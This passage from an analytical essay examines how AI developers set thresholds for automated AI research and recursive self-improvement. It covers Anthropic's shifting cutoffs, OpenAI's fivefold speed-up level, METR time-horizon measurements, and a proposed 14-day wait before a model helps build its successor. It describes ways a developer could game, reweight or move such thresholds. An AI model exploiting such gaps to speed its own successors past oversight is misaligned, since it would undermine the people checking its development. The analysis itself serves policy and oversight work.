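A developer can keep its threshold from shifting with its interests by choosing a number and publishing it before its models come close to it. That number is a stipulated cutoff, a precise line that someone chooses without claiming that it marks a difference in kind. The law contains many such cutoffs, including voting ages and speed limits. They work well enough, even though nobody thinks that people become wise overnight when they turn 18 or that driving suddenly becomes dangerous above 50 miles an hour.

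The small-steps argument doesn't work against a line like this. "If she is too young to vote today, she will be too young tomorrow" is false on the day before her eighteenth birthday, and lawmakers don't have to explain what changed. They only have to show that a line is worth having and that 18 is in a sensible range.

A stipulated line also limits how far a developer can mistime stronger safeguards. Suppose that these become necessary at some acceleration factor between 1.6 and 2.6, but nobody knows where. In the ten-per-cent series, a developer with a cutoff of 2 introduces them at release 8, at most three releases too early or too late.

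### What precise and vague rules do well

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer describes a rule as a generalisation that people follow even when it fails to serve its purpose. A restaurant that bans dogs to give its customers some peace will turn away a quiet guide dog and admit a noisy child. Schauer accepts such mistakes because rules make behaviour predictable and take decisions away from people who might make them badly. The second reason applies strongly to AI developers, who would otherwise decide when to start their own costly safeguards.

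Timothy Endicott, another legal philosopher, defends vague laws by arguing that a precise rule can be just as arbitrary as a vague one if circumstances vary in ways that no number captures. A law that set a minimum age and a maximum number of minutes for leaving a child alone would punish some careful parents and miss some negligent ones. A law against "neglect" lets a court consider the child, the place and the reason. AI research may resemble parenting more than driving in this respect, because the quantity a developer measures today may no longer matter in two years.

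Sorensen, an epistemicist who thinks vague words have sharp but unknowable boundaries, denies that vagueness has any function in law. He thinks its defenders confuse it with generality. The word "vehicle" is useful in a park's regulations because it covers many things, not because people are unsure whether it covers skateboards. In a true borderline case, a judge cannot find the right answer but has to rule as if she had. Safety reviewers who must write "met" or "not met" under a vague threshold are in much the same position.

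Traffic law combines precise rules with vague ones. A driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog can still be guilty of dangerous driving, and a driver who exceeds the limit on an empty road can't escape a fine by arguing that it was safe. A safety framework could work the same way. Reaching a set number would always trigger the safeguards, and the developer would also have a vague duty to introduce them earlier if it had other reasons for concern. Judgment could then bring the safeguards forward but never postpone them. Anthropic's pace route does the opposite, because it adds vague conditions on cause and trend to the doubling requirement, and these can only delay a determination.

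### Binding oneself in advance

A line fixed in advance also helps when every step in a chain looks worth taking, as it did to the self-torturer. A developer that has already committed to a cutoff of 2 only has to measure whether release 8 crosses it, and doesn't have to weigh the release's benefits against its risks.

A stipulated line is hard to hold because whoever committed to it can usually undo the commitment. The economist Thomas Schelling noted that "no gas" is an easier limit for two armies to respect than "some gas", because "some" leaves open how much. A ban on any use of AI in AI research would be similarly simple, but developers crossed that line long ago. An acceleration factor of 2 has no such advantage over 2.2. Being a round number helps a little, but speed limits stay in place mainly because someone other than the drivers sets them.

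OpenAI's framework explicitly says that OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The exception is not unreasonable, since a halt by one company might achieve little while its competitors continue. But it weakens the commitment under competitive pressure, when a company most needs one. A law that applied the same line to every developer would leave less reason for such an exception.

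### OpenAI's fivefold speed-up

OpenAI's Critical level, where development is supposed to halt, already has a numerical threshold. Its lagging indicator is a generational improvement in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

Critics of this level argue that it comes far too late. If "several months" means six, AI research at five times the 2024 pace would produce 30 months' worth of progress while OpenAI waited to see whether the speed-up lasted. Progress made on the way up to a factor of 5 brings the critics' total to roughly three years' worth, and they don't expect the acceleration to stop at 5. The ten-per-cent series passes 5 only at release 17, nine releases after it passes 2.

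They also object that OpenAI has not defined "generational improvement". The size of a generation would matter less if everyone could measure equivalent progress, because a step twice as large would also have taken about twice as long in 2024. But OpenAI hasn't specified how to tell whether two steps are equivalent. The critics cite an Epoch AI estimate of how fast the efficiency of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) improves. The upper end of its 95 per cent interval is about 3 times the lower end. If a speed-up were equally hard to measure, the estimate could be off by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction, so a true speed-up of 3 could be measured as more than 5.

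### A two-month time horizon instead

The critics propose that OpenAI halt when a model's METR time horizon reaches two months. They chose two months because a good researcher takes about that long to write a paper accepted at a leading machine learning conference. They admit that the figure is somewhat arbitrary and care more about having a concrete commitment.

A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not the model. METR times people on a set of tasks, gives models the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If a model completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks, its horizon is four hours. METR estimated a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (Lee,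 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

METR can only estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time if its collection includes enough tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Mythos Preview set the next record, at roughly 16 hours. According to Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, this was at the upper edge of METR's range, where METR cautioned that measurements were noisy. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, more than twenty times Mythos Preview's record. When the critics proposed their cutoff, METR had no reliable way to tell whether a model was at 50 hours or 350.

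METR extended its range in its November update, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original collection (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The old limit of 16 hours is therefore out of date, but the proposed cutoff is still almost nine times as long as a working week.

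If the trend held, a model at 40 hours would reach 350 hours, the time a researcher works in two months, in about 11 months. If "two months" instead meant all 1,440 hours on the clock, the wait would be about 19 months. The critics would need to specify whether they mean working hours or clock hours.

Measuring how long people take is also more expensive for longer tasks. Timing three experts on each of twenty two-month tasks would take ten years of paid work, so METR will probably have to estimate many of the times instead. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler examined how errors in the human times affect the results. An error as large as the typical difference between two people could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current trend, this would make a fixed cutoff trigger more than four months early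 or late.

The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10 per cent in every variation. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount changes their level but not how fast they grow. This is a reason to base the cutoff on the pace of progress, as Anthropic does, rather than the level a model has reached. But growth takes longer to measure, because it requires several models spread over many months.

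Even equal multiples of the horizon may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly all equally hard for the models. Above that range, difficulty rose more steadily with the logarithm of human time, so equal multiples may be closer to equal progress near a two-month cutoff, though the evidence doesn't cover tasks that long.

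The critics' cutoff would also be hard to apply in practice, because a developer that adopted it would have to arrange for someone to measure every model, including those it never releases. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has limited capacity and may skip some releases.

### Where the vagueness returns

These proposals all replace a vague word with a measured quantity, so their precision depends on how well people agree on what to measure.

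Whether a model meets a threshold can depend on the tasks used to test it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50 per cent horizon on OpenAI's own work was therefore probably a few hours, while Astra's on METR's tasks was about a working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, requires 80 per cent success and estimates horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. He calculates that the horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

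OpenAI's breakdown shows how this can happen within one company. Its agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Suppose an index covers only these three kinds of work and the cutoff is 50 per cent. A developer could defend either of two sets of weights. With equal weights, the agents score 46 per cent and are below the line. With 60 per cent of the weight on monitoring and 20 per cent on each of the others, they score 59 per cent and are above it.

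OpenAI has also proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the idea but cautions that the measure covers only pretraining and that scores depend on the test data and on how a model splits text into pieces. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, so a cutoff based on perplexity alone would have missed that progress.

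METR's index estimate for Anthropic has a similar weakness. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index measures easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the improvement. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models that do very well on tasks a computer can mark may still be poor at deciding what research is worth doing.

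Attribution is harder to settle by stipulation. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of Anthropic's speed-up, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. A developer could decide in advance how to divide the credit, but would still need data on what each input contributed.

A threshold could also leave out attribution, the question of how much of the acceleration AI caused. A July 2026 proposal for common thresholds across the industry does something close to this. It is meant to let outsiders compare companies and check whether a model has crossed a line, and to prevent a race to the bottom in safety standards. The proposal derives its thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons from expected harm, but for automated AI research it uses the observed rate of AI progress. If only the rate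 counts, a developer might have to introduce safeguards because hiring a thousand people sped up its progress, but that seems acceptable if it removes such a vague condition. A bigger drawback is that the rate can be observed only after progress has sped up. Anthropic's threshold avoids this by also counting expected progress.

People also have to agree on which models belong in the series, and they should do so before they have the estimates. Including unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9, so with a cutoff of 1.8 the verdict would have depended on whether those models counted.

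### Moving the line

The main objection to a stipulated cutoff is that whoever chose it can choose another. If 2 was never special, 2.1 can't be much worse, and the same reasoning leads from 2.1 to 2.2. The sorites then applies to the cutoff instead of the models. Suppose a developer raises its cutoff by 5 per cent with each release of the ten-per-cent series. The series crosses the cutoff at release 15 instead of release 8, when research is more than four times as fast as at the start. If the cutoff rises by 10 per cent each time, the series never crosses it.

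Anthropic's research threshold has changed several times. The policy in force in 2025 had two levels. The lower one was the entry-level researcher standard that Anthropic applied to Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The higher one was growth in the effective scale of AI training at twice the average pace from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic roughly estimated that average at 35-fold a year, so doubling the pace meant fitting two years of growth into one, or about 1,000-fold growth in a single year.

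Version 3.0, in February 2026, moved the threshold to the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic explained that its earlier thresholds had been more ambiguous than it expected. In April, Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview under version 3.1 and looked for a doubling of progress itself. Version 3.4, in July, contains the current baselines and conditions, which are meant to separate AI's contribution from other causes.

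These changes did not all make the threshold harder to meet. Replacing Anthropic's entire research staff is a far more demanding standard than replacing one junior employee. But the new baseline for the pace of progress may be lower. In Anthropic's current example, 81-fold growth in a year counts as a doubling. Measured against the old baseline of 35-fold growth, the same year would have an acceleration factor of only about 1.24. (The example is just an illustration, so the real difference could be smaller.)

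The timing of the change looks worse than its direction, because Anthropic replaced the lower level in the same month that it placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone" near that level. The change gave the company little practical benefit at the time, since it was already doing what the old level required. But outsiders who had relied on the 2025 wording never got a final verdict under it.

Mowshowitz doubts that documents a company writes for itself can bind it. In thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate policy that he describes as "for real". He expects a developer could game its risk reports if it wanted to. He also sees no explanation of how Anthropic would notice that it could no longer build AI safely.

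Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gives part of a defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He acknowledges mistakes but argues that the company's record supports its strategy, since it has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its lead for safety. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he also accepts that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

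The record is relevant, but it doesn't resolve Mowshowitz's last point. "If we came to believe" is itself a vague threshold, and a company could lose confidence in small steps without deciding that it had stopped believing. The better defence of the revisions is that Anthropic had good reasons for them. A threshold that no longer tracks the risk isn't worth keeping just because someone wrote it down, and a ban on revising it would encourage developers to write vague thresholds in the first place.

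A developer could remain free to revise its line but apply each change only to models whose training starts later, so that it couldn't avoid a crossing by moving the line. For a year, it could also publish its verdict under both the old line and the new one, so that outsiders could see any crossing the change had prevented. Approval by someone without a stake in the release would help more, but few outsiders are in a position to give it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that groups such as METR depend on the companies' own policies for access.

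Measurements also change, even when the threshold stays the same. When METR (2026) moved to a larger collection of tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Most new values fell within the old confidence intervals, but a model just below a cutoff could have ended up just above it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the larger collection, too, as "nearly saturated". A framework that relies on an outside index should therefore specify which version counts and what happens when a new one appears.

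### A wait of fourteen days

On 30 November 2026, three weeks after Anthropic declared its threshold met, Amodei announced a different kind of cutoff, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The Straits Times reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay and that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time. He wants Congress to make the longer period mandatory for all frontier developers. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares that period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and a qualified agency could extend it.

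A 14-day waiting period avoids most of the judgments that make the research automation threshold difficult. Anyone can apply it by counting days, without having to measure an acceleration factor, divide the credit between people and AI, or forecast the next model. The wait also applies to a model whose abilities the developer has badly underestimated.

A mandatory wait also puts a firm limit on recursive self-improvement. If every model must wait before it helps to build the next, a 14-day wait allows a chain of at most 26 models a year, and a 90-day wait allows at most four, however fast the rest of the work becomes.

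How much the wait slows ordinary progress depends on how often new models appear. Suppose a developer finishes one every 45 days, which is close to how often Anthropic finished Models 2, 3 and 4. Suppose also that the models follow the ten-per-cent series, that each one's factor is the pace of research with its help, and that researchers use the best model whose wait is over. In the 45 days after release 8, the results are:

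| Wait | Longest chain in a year | First later model it can help to build | Loss of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 models | The next | 3% |
| 60 days | 6 models | The second | 12% |
| 90 days | 4 models | The third | 17% |

The loss is small because the developer can keep using the previous models, which are almost as good. A waiting period therefore does little to slow a long series of small steps. It is much more useful against a sudden jump, because it gives people time to study an unusually capable model before that model starts work on its successor.

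The rule still requires some judgments, because it covers models that advance the frontier, and "advance" is vague. If a developer exempted every model that it couldn't distinguish from the previous one, no model in the ten-per-cent series would ever have to wait, because the difference between neighbouring releases is always within the measurement error. If it compared each new model with the last one that had waited, every fourth release would have to wait. Applying the wait to every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power would be simpler, but a developer could then stay just below that amount.

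Someone also has to decide what counts as the end of training. Developers often keep training a model after they have begun to use it, and a small round of extra training might or might not reset the end date.

The exemption for safety work causes more trouble, because research on safety and research on capabilities overlap a great deal. An AI system that finds bugs in the training software makes the next model safer, but also more capable and probably quicker to build. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between the two kinds of research. Exempting a fixed list of tasks and forbidding everything else for 14 days would leave less to interpretation.

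Tech Trenches also complains that outsiders can't observe the wait. That is a fair criticism of an internal promise, although Mother Jones reports that six METR employees are to have "employee-like" access at Anthropic. They could in principle inspect the logs, and would find it much easier to check when researchers first used a model than whether it had doubled the pace of progress.

The right length for the wait is also a matter of judgment. Two weeks may be long enough for a set of automated tests but not for an investigation like METR's, which took eleven weeks. Only the upper end of Amodei's proposed range would allow for one. A longer wait also sets a developer back further if competitors don't observe it. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as calling a separate six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months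 apart.

If the agency could extend the wait, it would have to decide whether a model needed more study, which would bring back some of the judgment that a fixed number of days avoids. If the agency can't decide and the wait expires after 90 days, the model can be used to develop its successor despite the agency's doubts. If the wait instead continues until the agency is satisfied, the developer has to show that the model is safe enough, as under a rule-out standard.
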